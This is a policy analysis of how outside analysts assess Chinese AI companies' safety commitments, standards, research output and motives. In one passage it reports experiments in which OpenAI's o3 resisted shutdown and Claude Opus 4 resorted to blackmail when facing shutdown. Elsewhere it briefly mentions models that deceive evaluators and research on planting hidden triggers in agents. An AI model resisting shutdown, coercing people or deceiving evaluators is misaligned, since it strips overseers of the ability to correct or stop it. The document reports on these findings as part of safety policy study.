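# How outside analysts judge the safety and alignment aims of Chinese AI developers

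## The companies, what they have promised, and who assesses them

China's leading AI companies have publicly promised to test their models before release and to guard against severe risks, and a small group of outside analysts has tried to assess how seriously to take those promises. The analysts study frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They are mainly concerned with two kinds of catastrophe: biological, chemical or cyber attacks that AI makes easier, and a loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. They disagree about whether the companies sincerely hold their stated safety aims, how much safety work goes unpublished, and whether the people who build the models are becoming more worried about catastrophe.

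### Nine companies and a state laboratory

The assessments focus on nine companies, though few cover all nine. Four are large internet companies: Alibaba, the retail and cloud company that makes the Qwen models; Tencent, which runs WeChat and makes the Hunyuan models; ByteDance, which owns TikTok; and Baidu, the search company.

The other five are start-ups: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. DeepSeek was little known until January 2025, when it released one of the world's best open-source models. Premier Li Qiang invited its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the draft of the government's annual work report, as Singer (2025) noted in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. A joint American and British evaluation that Lawfare cited found that Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was about level with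 the best American models of six months earlier. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, sells mainly to businesses. In August 2026 it said that its new GLM-5.3 model had outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026).

Some of these firms have invested in others. Alibaba has backed Moonshot, and both Alibaba and Tencent have backed MiniMax. In October 2026 Tencent was also supporting a DeepSeek funding round of at least $12 billion, as Peng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*.

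Shanghai AI Lab is a state-backed research institute that also tests other developers' models. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that a model should not cross.

Most of these developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted at least seven Chinese developers releasing highly capable systems this way. Open release affects any safety promise a developer makes, because users can then remove the model's safeguards, and the developer no longer fully controls the model and cannot repair every copy.

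### The promises

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including only one from China, Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments. Each signatory undertakes to publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what level triggers action, and what the action is. The UK government announced that, in the extreme case, signatories would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. It added names to the list on its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that the new Chinese signatories were the start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI. The report came three days before the Paris summit, by which signatories were due to share their work.

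A domestic pledge had meanwhile drawn in far more of the industry. On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). The alliance works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax all signed, and so did Huawei. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) sets out six pledges:

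- to give resources to dedicated safety teams
- to test models rigorously, including by red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its faults
- to strengthen data security
- to secure the hardware and software that AI runs on
- to be more transparent and allow outside oversight
- to advance research on frontier safety

CAICT then asked the signatories to describe their team structures and test datasets by 15 March 2025, so it could compile good practice for the industry.

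The Seoul and alliance commitments overlap heavily, and Singer thought the Seoul wording had directly inspired the Chinese text. But the Seoul commitments focus on red lines and what a company does when a model reaches one. The alliance commitments cover data and infrastructure more fully and include a line on open-source releases.

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several partners issued a restatement of the commitments in the name of members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reprinted the full text in Chinese and English. The restatement adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and new language on preventing the misuse of AI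 in frontier fields. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called the pledges "slightly expanded" and noted that DeepSeek was absent from this second round.

The restated text is loose on the points that matter most to an assessor. Each company sets its own "realistic" risk baselines. It promises to red-team a model before releasing or updating it, and to tell the public about the model's capabilities, limitations and potential risks. It does not promise to publish test results, or to withhold a model, however dangerous. A company could test thoroughly, publish none of the results and still claim to have kept its commitments, whereas a Seoul signatory that never publishes a safety framework has clearly broken one. Analysts disagree about how much either pledge shows about the companies' intentions.

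### What the law requires

China's binding rules mostly cover other risks. In a 2024 talk, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, described three sets of these rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services (Ng, in *AI Policy in China*). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on most of them. A company that offers a generative AI service must file it with an algorithm registry and assess its safety. Other rules require labels on synthetic media.

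National standards that took effect in November 2025 list 31 risks under five headings: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and risks particular to certain fields of use. Developers must fine-tune their models on at least 200 examples for each risk. The standards are formally only "recommended", but according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025), regulators treat them as requirements in practice, because companies have to hand over their keyword libraries and evaluation datasets when they register.

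An early technical document for these standards mentioned the severe risks of deception, self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. The drafters removed the passage from the draft standard and did not restore it in the final version.

Such risks appear instead in a voluntary document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which has issued a new version every September since 2024. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse to shut down. It also calls for work towards agreed norms on catastrophic risk.

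However, the line between voluntary and compulsory is not sharp. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said in an interview (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)) that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators can measure companies against it. Ng similarly said of the registry that if officials came to worry about AI-aided biological weapons, they could plausibly ask developers to cover them in the self-assessment they already do.

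In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Lee (2026) argued that Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking rules, especially on politically sensitive content, than about a future capability threshold, because a violation can endanger the business. Official advice currently gives them little reason to change these priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

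### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word in all these documents is *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security" and, in official use, also covers political security. Translators struggle with it. The English text of the 2025 commitments uses "security and safety", while ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) uses "Safety/Security".

TC260's framework applies the word *anquan* to risks as different as models that deceive their testers and foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay that set out six categories of AI risk. According to Lee, he began with political security and the danger that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest.

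This makes a company's promise hard to interpret. The first of the 2025 commitments is to set up an *anquan* team. A company could meet it with content reviewers who keep forbidden political topics out of a chatbot, with network engineers, or with researchers who check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. An English reader who sees "safety team" will probably picture the researchers. There may have been no intent to mislead, since the word normally has this range of meanings in Chinese.

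China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argued that key parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety are themselves unsafe by the standards of freer societies. If so, a company could sincerely hold and heavily fund *anquan* aims that its foreign assessors would not want. Lee similarly asked whose control Xi Jinping meant when he called for keeping AI under "human control". Looking at which risks a company names and tests for is more useful than looking at whether it uses the word *anquan*.

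### Who does the assessing

The assessors rely on different evidence. Concordia AI works from Chinese-language policy papers, research and company documents. It also co-wrote Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework, so it is involved in the field it describes. Foreign think tanks such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where Singer works, mostly look for signs of intent in pledges and policy, and some, like the Center for a New American Security, start from the threat to the United States. Scorecard makers grade companies against a fixed list of questions, as in the AI Safety Index. Market researchers count what companies publish. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a Californian firm, searched 857 model releases by the nine companies for published safety results, a method that cannot detect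 tests a company ran privately. Testers, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and Western government bodies, run the models themselves and learn how they behave, but not why the developer left them that way.

### Three ways to read a stated aim

A stated aim is what a developer publicly says its safety work or its models' behaviour should achieve. It may guide the company's decisions, meet a legal duty (or something regulators treat as one), or be meant for an audience such as foreign customers, investors or summit hosts. Compliance signalling is making safety statements to satisfy regulators or audiences, whether or not those statements guide the company's decisions.

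There is some evidence for each of the three readings. The registration rules support the legal one. A small difference between the Chinese and English versions of the 2025 commitments supports the audience reading: self-discipline earns the trust of "society" in the Chinese and of "the international community" in the English. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also judged that the government backs CnAISDA mainly because it wants a part in global discussions. However, DeepSeek reportedly evaluates its models for frontier risks without publishing the results, which looks like work done for the company's own use. That evidence is thin because it rests on a press report, which also reaches an audience.

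The readings lead to different expectations about what a company will do.

| | The aim guides decisions | The aim meets a legal duty | The aim is for an audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Results appear, including bad ones, or the company explains why it withholds them | Documents go to the regulator and little reaches the public | Pledges and frameworks appear around summits and launches, with few results |
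| Spending | Staff and computing power go to severe-risk tests, year after year | Money goes to content filters, labelling and filing | Money goes to events and reports more than to testing |
| Release decisions | The company delays, restricts or changes some models because of what its tests found | The company waits for registration and for nothing else | Releases keep to schedule whatever the tests found |
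| Conduct that no rule requires | It continues when outsiders cannot see it | It is rare until a rule arrives | It happens where outsiders can see it |

Publication is the easiest of these to check but the weakest evidence of motive. A company that takes severe risks seriously may keep results private to avoid helping rivals or attackers, and a company that wants praise may publish a lot. Spending would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see the budgets.

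Holding back a finished model ought to be the best test of the three readings, because the company loses money and reputation by doing it, but the motive can still be unclear. A Chinese company that keeps its weights to itself may be worried about misuse, or it may be following trade policy. OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips* reported that in July 2026 the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of model weights. By late October China had new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* did not expect to end open-weight releases.

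The readings can all be partly true of one company. It might hire its first safety testers because CAICT asked about team structure, advertise them to customers abroad, and later delay a model because of something the testers found. Its motives can also vary by risk. It might work on political content mainly because the law requires it, and on biological weapons mainly because its own researchers push for it.

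## Concordia AI's reports on the state of AI safety in China

Concordia AI has regularly published its survey *State of AI Safety in China* since 2023. The 2026 edition, released on 14 July, suggests that companies lead only a small part of the published research. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reported that the survey identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. The other eight must include state laboratories as well as companies, and one laboratory, Shanghai AI Lab, co-authored about one paper in ten.

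The series also records a fast rise in the number of Chinese safety papers. Whether that rise is evidence about Alibaba or DeepSeek depends on which papers Concordia AI counts and who writes them.

### How Concordia AI compiles the reports

Concordia AI published the first edition in October 2023 under its earlier name, Concordia Consulting. According to *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the report was about 160 pages long and was meant to address the limited international understanding of Chinese thinking on AI safety. Concordia AI published an update, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), in May 2024 and further editions in 2025 and 2026.

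According to Concordia AI, the first two editions covered domestic and international governance, technical research, expert views and corporate governance. The 2024 edition also had a section on public opinion. Between editions, the newsletter *AI Safety in China* follows the same subjects.

For policy, the staff read Chinese laws, draft standards, speeches and think tank reports. The newsletter usually gives a document's background and content, then discusses its implications in a separate passage, so readers can tell the document from Concordia AI's opinion of it. Expert views come from essays and lectures by prominent people. In a recent lecture, for example, Zhang Yaqin, a professor at Tsinghua University, put the threat of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse at "medium", up from "low". Such excerpts show that a senior figure holds a view, but not how common the view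 is. Many of the people quoted work in universities or government bodies.

On companies, Concordia AI depends heavily on what the companies and their industry associations make public, so private tests can escape it.

The 2024 edition covered frontier models and narrow systems in dangerous fields, such as models for bioengineering. It left out military weapons, data security and the protection of model weights from theft. These exclusions remove much of what Chinese companies mean by *anquan*, so the edition's paper counts are more useful than counts from a search for that word.

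### The paper counts

For the 2024 edition, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 that were relevant to frontier safety and had a "substantial contribution" from Chinese authors. A paper had to study a frontier model, which usually meant a large model or an AI model for scientific research. Concordia AI accepted that this would exclude many safety papers on smaller models because it wanted a clearly defined dataset.

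It then sorted the papers by direction:

- alignment, which is about controlling what AI systems tend to do
- robustness to attack
- systemic safety, which includes cyberattacks, scientific misuse, deepfake detection and watermarking
- monitoring, which covers both tests for dangerous capabilities and attempts to explain a model's internal workings

Alignment was the largest group. There was little work on explaining the internals of frontier models, partly because the rule excluded smaller models, which much of that research uses.

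| Period | Frontier safety papers a month | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 | Average over seven months |
| Six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15 | Average over six months |
| June 2025 | About 36 | One month |
| April 2026 | 57 | One month |

The reported monthly count rose nearly fourfold between spring 2024 and April 2026. But the first two figures are averages and the last two are for single months, which a conference deadline can push up. EconoTimes gave the later counts without explaining how papers were counted, so they may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Even a small change in the definition of a frontier model could affect the count, since a model that was frontier in 2023 would be well behind by 2026. The rise from 36 to 57 papers, about 58% in ten months, is probably the safer comparison because both figures come from the 2026 report.

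Concordia AI has changed its criteria for listing key research groups before. It listed 13 groups in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024. The list shrank, even though the number of papers had more than doubled, because a group now needed at least one researcher who was among the last two or three authors on three or more frontier safety papers. (In this field, the people who guide the research are usually listed last.) Five groups dropped out, two at Tsinghua merged, and four joined. The rise from 11 groups to 28 in 2026 shows a large increase only if the criteria stayed the same.

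### Who writes the papers

At least two of the 11 groups in the 2024 edition, ByteDance's Responsible AI team and Microsoft Research Asia, belonged to companies. Microsoft is American, and Concordia AI left ByteDance off its map of where the groups worked because researchers based in the United States had done the relevant work. So although this edition was the first to document a surge in Chinese safety research, it included very little safety research by Chinese companies in China.

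The method misses some company work. When a professor is the senior author, the university group gets the credit in the list of key groups, even if company staff did much of the work. For example, engineers from Tencent's WeChat AI worked with Peking University on planting hidden triggers in AI agents, and RealAI, a safety start-up, worked with a Tsinghua group on using doctored images to fool Google's and OpenAI's models. The published figures for 2026 don't divide the 57 papers between companies and universities, and the list is only a rough substitute for that breakdown.

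Concordia AI's total also combines papers with very different aims. Its scheme counts watermarking and deepfake detection as frontier safety, and the ByteDance team published on watermarking. Because of the labelling rules for synthetic media, a company has a reason to fund this research even if it has no interest in preventing catastrophes. The same team also wrote about "unlearning", which means removing particular knowledge or behaviour from a model. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, put that paper on its list of the best machine learning safety papers of 2023. Shanghai AI Lab's FLAMES benchmark tests for ordinary harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony.

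A growing number of safety papers is good evidence that more Chinese researchers can and want to do this work. By itself, it doesn't show that developers are more worried, because a professor can publish papers on deceptive models without anyone at Moonshot changing a release. To infer that developers are more worried, one would need to know that they pay for the research, or that their engineers read it and change models because of it.

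Funding would be a better guide, but the figures are poor. EconoTimes reported that Nick Corvino, who writes on Chinese AI safety for the newsletter ChinaTalk, described independent safety researchers as having "basically no money". He argued that the rules for non-profits and the lack of philanthropy favour work inside established institutions. That would help explain why universities dominate the list. It also means that most of the researchers best placed to criticise the companies have to consider how their own employers might react.

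### Company practice between the editions

In May 2024 Concordia AI found that several influential industry associations had set up projects or committees on AI safety and security, which worked mainly on content and data security and much less on frontier risk. Companies were more visible in standards work, where employees of Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, were the main writers of an international standard for testing the security of language models. A companion standard included five tests for "excessive agency", to guard against unintended consequences when a model takes actions.

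The alliance commitments came seven months later and gave Concordia AI something more concrete to track. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed their practices under the six pledges. The number of signatories had grown from 17 to 22 by January 2026, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance in industry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reported that 13 companies signed a further set of commitments on AI agents in February 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, the companies went from joining committees to signing pledges and publicly describing how they meet them.

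The companies supplied these descriptions themselves, and describing a testing process does not show how the models performed. CAICT's report gives some idea of what the practices contain. Its example of how a developer should set limits for frontier risks is OpenAI's framework, which allows deployment only of models at medium risk or below. By contrast, it praises Alibaba for a process that covers personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. Its account of industry testing has a similar split. The Chinese alliance tests content safety, data security and ethics, while the Frontier Model Forum, an association of mostly American developers, and METR, an American evaluator, work on dangerous capability thresholds.

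CAICT had good reason to present Chinese companies favorably, since it runs the commitments and thanked Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu for their help with the report. If it had known of a strong Chinese example of a frontier risk threshold, it would probably have used it. But the report is also meant for banks, hospitals and telecoms operators, which would have little use for a threshold for biological weapons, so the choice of examples is only weak evidence that CAICT knew of no strong Chinese one.

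According to the same report, AI safety in large companies usually belongs to one business department, but managing an AI system also involves the IT, research and legal departments. CAICT's heading for the problem translates roughly as "a small department can hardly move a big group". If that is right, a sincere and well-informed safety team may still have little effect on what its company releases.

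More recent issues of the newsletter report more on decisions inside the companies, which paper counts can't show. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI covered a staged release of GLM-5.3 and a new safety department at ByteDance.

### How official bodies rank loss of control

Companies also take their priorities from the state, and Concordia AI's reading of Chinese documents is especially useful on this point. CAICT, a think tank, ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority in a 58-page report of 24 November 2025. The report ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control and AI self-awareness rated very high on severity but low on the other two. Data leaks by chatbots in some industries were a medium priority because they are already common, though each does limited damage. The top category was for severe harms that are already occurring.

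This is a reasonable way to allocate inspectors' time, but it suits catastrophic risks badly. Under these rules, a danger gains priority once the technology is mature and the harm is likely, and by then there may be little time to prepare. CAICT partly allowed for this by calling for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed their importance. It also relayed CAICT's observation that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. Domestic tests therefore give companies another reason to put compliance first.

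CAICT's January 2026 report cited evidence about loss of control in a passage that named only American models. It described experiments by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, and a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, resorted to blackmail 84% of the time.

Three months after the ranking, CAICT added a "frontier safety" category to its testing benchmark, covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. Concordia AI called this a significant expansion but noted that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks. It could not say when CAICT would test for the rest and publish the results.

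By September 2026 official language had become stronger. On 10 September Concordia AI published a newsletter issue with a headline saying that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks. Four days later TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. Research institutes and companies helped draft it under the internet regulator's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

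Framework 3.0 includes "preventing loss of control" in one of its five governing principles. In the preface, TC260 wrote that AI already shows signs of accelerating self-improvement, and that people should be alert to whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. TC260 thus treats the problem as already emerging, a different emphasis from CAICT's "low near-term likelihood". The framework also has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

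Even so, the framework does not contradict CAICT's ranking. It describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority, and an official body can warn about a danger at length but still give it lower priority than other dangers when assigning staff and tests. The two bodies also overlap, since Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair of the AI safety working group that TC260 set up in March 2026.

On the day the framework came out, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic researchers about this risk had drawn attention in China, but that policymakers there had already been preparing for some of the same risks.

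All this gives the companies stronger advice but few new duties. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, summarised an interview with Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing. According to his summary, Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. If companies now begin to test for loss of control, they will deserve some of the credit, though they will also know from the framework what officials may ask for next.

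### Concordia AI's position

Concordia AI has access that foreign analysts mostly lack. Its staff read journal essays such as one by Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who argued that the central government should have legal power to suspend the development of extremely dangerous AI. They also attend and host meetings with Chinese policymakers. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the organisation ran its own safety forum in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which opened with remarks by Premier Li Qiang.

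But Concordia AI also helps to shape what it reports on. It wrote the risk framework, which companies could adopt, with Shanghai AI Lab, a major source of the papers it counts. The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety. When Concordia AI assesses the national standards from that group, it will be judging work led by the head of a partner organisation. Concordia AI's staff also contribute to research, including a paper on AI deception led by Peking University, and it runs a platform that tests models for frontier risks.

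Concordia AI also has ties to foreign assessors and developers. It briefed Google DeepMind, the Frontier Model Forum and the Brookings Institution on its first report, and in 2026 it co-hosted a workshop on AI crises with the Carnegie Endowment and others. So when Concordia AI and Carnegie agree that Chinese concern is growing, their judgments are not wholly independent.

The more obvious worry is political. China Media Project argued that the Communist Party's aim of using AI to build national strength seriously constrains Chinese companies and scientists. Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing and needs invitations to state-backed conferences, presumably works under similar limits. It would struggle to argue that political censorship has no place in AI safety, or to accuse a favoured company of signing pledges for show.

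Concordia AI's purpose may influence its reports as much as politics does. The organisation brings Chinese and Western experts together, and that work makes most sense if both sides take the risks seriously. Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute unrelated to the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed Concordia AI's leaders for its podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The podcast introduced the interview by saying that China's AI safety work is "much more advanced" than people generally appreciate, and concluded that international coordination is therefore quite possible. An organisation that hopes for that conclusion might give encouraging documents more weight than they deserve.

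Neither pressure seems to have stopped Concordia AI from reporting bad news. In December 2025 it praised an expert report on catastrophic risks from the World Internet Conference, a major state forum, but noted that the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI. It concluded that experts were driving the discussion and that top political leaders had not yet joined it. In May 2026 it reported in a headline that safety against loss of control was stagnating in the models it tested.

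These criticisms are mostly about gaps, such as a risk that a document leaves out, a plan with no clear means of implementation, or a test that CAICT has not yet scheduled. Neither the December 2025 issue nor *AI Safety in China #26* discusses whether a company means what it signed. Both cover Chinese tests of political compliance or content safety without assessing whether those tests are a good use of effort.

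Readers can check some of Concordia AI's work. It published the dataset and method behind its 2024 paper counts, and told readers to judge the quality of the papers for themselves. Each issue of the newsletter ends with a list of the organisation's own events, partners and research, so many of its ties are easy to find. This openness makes factual errors easier to catch than a selective choice of subjects. Concordia AI is a strong source on who signed a pledge or what a standard contains, but its silence about a company's motives should not count in the company's favour.

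## What think tanks conclude from the pledges and from Chinese politics

Foreign think tanks have been more willing than Concordia AI to judge what the pledges mean, and they have reached opposite conclusions from largely the same documents. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese and Western developers were making increasingly similar promises about severe risks. Their critics believe that Chinese companies serve the Communist Party regardless of what they sign.

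The disagreement matters for policy because a common American argument about AI depends partly on what Chinese developers and their government want. As Thompson (2026) describes it in *How China Thinks About AI*, the argument is that the United States should slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. Thompson complained that many people in the industry who defend American strategy this way first admit that they are not China experts.

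### Convergence on paper

In January 2025, a month after the 17 Chinese companies signed the alliance commitments, Singer compared the text with the Seoul commitments and found a "surprising consensus" among leading developers in both countries on the need for safeguards. His argument is based mostly on three promises that both groups of companies make: to red-team their models for severe threats, to be open about what frontier models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures to keep those models secure. Some of the wording is identical.

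Matching texts show a consensus among developers only if companies that sign similar promises hold similar views. That assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because the Chinese companies signed a text that came to them through an industry body. The alliance led the effort under the industry ministry's guidance, CAICT announced the result, and Singer himself thought the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. If the drafters worked from the Seoul text, they would have produced identical phrases whether or not anyone at Baidu or Tencent had thought about severe threats.

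Outsiders can still learn something from a signature if the company was free to withhold it. DeepSeek was absent from the July 2025 restatement, which suggests that companies had some choice. Singer also noted that the organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and that the lack of signatures there did not necessarily mean the companies were uninterested. Likewise, the signatures that CAICT collected seven months later do not necessarily mean the companies were interested.

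The two texts agree most closely on the promises that are easiest to keep. A company can red-team a model and appoint a safety team without delaying anything, but a red line may one day stop it from launching a model, and the Chinese text has no red lines. Singer suggested that red lines could have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. If he is right, the drafters left them out more because of the political situation than because of the companies' opinions.

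Singer had better evidence for his view of what the pledge might lead to. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance, led by CAICT officials, made recommendations and drew up a joint pledge of self-discipline. The government later used that work as the basis for its rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. He also thought China tended to launch a domestic version of an idea shortly before joining the international one. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on frontier risks from the first international AI summit.

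On this view, the alliance commitments may be a good guide to future requirements but a poorer one to what the companies want, since a company that expects a rule has reason to sign early.

### The wider official meaning of "AI safety"

Singer's colleague Matt Sheehan made a related argument about the state in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024). He argued that official Chinese usage of "AI safety" had widened to include catastrophic risk. When party leaders used to call for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable, the context suggested they meant national security and China's control over the technology. The safety evaluations in the first AI regulations were likewise meant to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights.

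Sheehan traced the change to senior scientists. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, argued in a paper he co-wrote that a system able to improve itself repeatedly would cause a catastrophe unless people prepared countermeasures. Gao has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership. Also in 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control", and Xi Jinping used almost the same words in October 2023.

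Sheehan's best evidence comes from the Third Plenum of July 2024, a meeting at which party leaders set economic and social policy. Its decision called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. This clause appears in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and biosecurity and immediately after cybersecurity. A different section covers AI-generated content. Sheehan was therefore confident that the clause did not refer to content control. An expert interviewed by the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, read the clause the same way.

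What the clause does refer to is less clear. It appears in a list of public hazards, so it could cover either a faulty AI system that causes an industrial accident or one that escapes control. Official commentary did not settle the question. One explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an opinion article in the *People's Daily* called for research into "frontier safety technology" and ways to keep large general-purpose models controllable. Sheehan also left open whether China signed the Bletchley Declaration out of concern or to keep its place in international talks, since the declaration created no new obligations for anyone.

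Later official language fits his argument better. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong forum post by jacquesthibs (2026), reports that the party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an article in mid-November 2026 warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. However, the article may represent only the journal's view, and it did not call for slower development.

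The companies have not fully adopted these concerns. Sheehan observed that academics dominated Chinese policy debates about AI, that business leaders had less appetite or ability to shape them than their American counterparts, and that leading companies had published relatively little safety research. He did mention one chief executive who had spoken up, Zhang Peng of Zhipu, who joined Chinese and foreign scientists in signing a March 2024 statement on red lines for frontier AI development. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments two months later.

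Zhang's signature is better evidence of a sincere aim than a collective pledge, because he signed in his own name nine months before the alliance asked anyone to sign. But signing required little of Zhipu and may have impressed foreigners. By late 2026, jacquesthibs reported, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was describing self-improving AI as "a very plain idea". Company leaders were discussing self-improvement as a goal while the party's leading journal was warning about runaway self-improvement.

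The post suggested that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI to match people but do not yet expect it to far surpass them. If so, the companies could sincerely support human control of AI in general and still see little danger in their own plans.

### CnAISDA and the unkept promises

In 2024 Sheehan suggested watching whether China would set up an institution for frontier safety like the American and British AI safety institutes. CnAISDA, launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025, partly fits that description. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

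Think tank analysts found that CnAISDA existed mainly to represent China abroad. Unlike the American and British institutes, it did not appear to be set up to test models, although several of its members, including CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, run their own tests. Its address and phone number belonged to Tsinghua University. Its leading figures included Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

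Singer and colleagues thought that experts like these were genuinely worried about catastrophe, while the party's support probably had more to do with joining global discussions. They were puzzled by one member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, which coordinates industry associations, including the one for semiconductors, and does work for the military industry. They speculated that it was there to speak for development and balance the members who cared most about safety.

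In an October 2025 AI Frontiers article, the same three analysts asked whether CnAISDA was a serious national commitment or mostly talk. It had no dedicated staff or budget and no Chinese-language website. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful planning agency, had confirmed that the government backed it. But many observers had read the Third Plenum's call for a supervision system as a hint that China would create a domestic testing institute, and CnAISDA was so far a platform for talking to foreigners.

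CnAISDA's members are research bodies, so it provides little evidence about the companies. Even if Yao and Xue are entirely sincere, that might not affect what Alibaba releases.

The article also checked whether companies had kept their promises, and found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. The analysts added that compliance elsewhere was patchy, and that whether Chinese developers kept their commitments would be a key sign of how much they cared about safety.

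This finding covers only three companies, since Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were the only Chinese developers that had joined the Seoul list by the time of the Paris summit. Foreign signatories had also missed their commitments, which makes the Chinese failures weaker evidence of bad faith. Even if half of all signatories had complied, there would be a one-in-eight chance that three chosen at random had all failed.

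However, the companies cannot easily claim that they didn't know how to write a risk framework. They have had a local example to copy since July 2025, when Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published their framework and an analysis of Chinese and foreign models based on it. The lab used Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI safety institute, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked on how closely the lab's choice of risks and methods resembled British and American work. A company that still published no framework may have lacked staff, or may have been unwilling to let a published threshold interfere with its release schedule.

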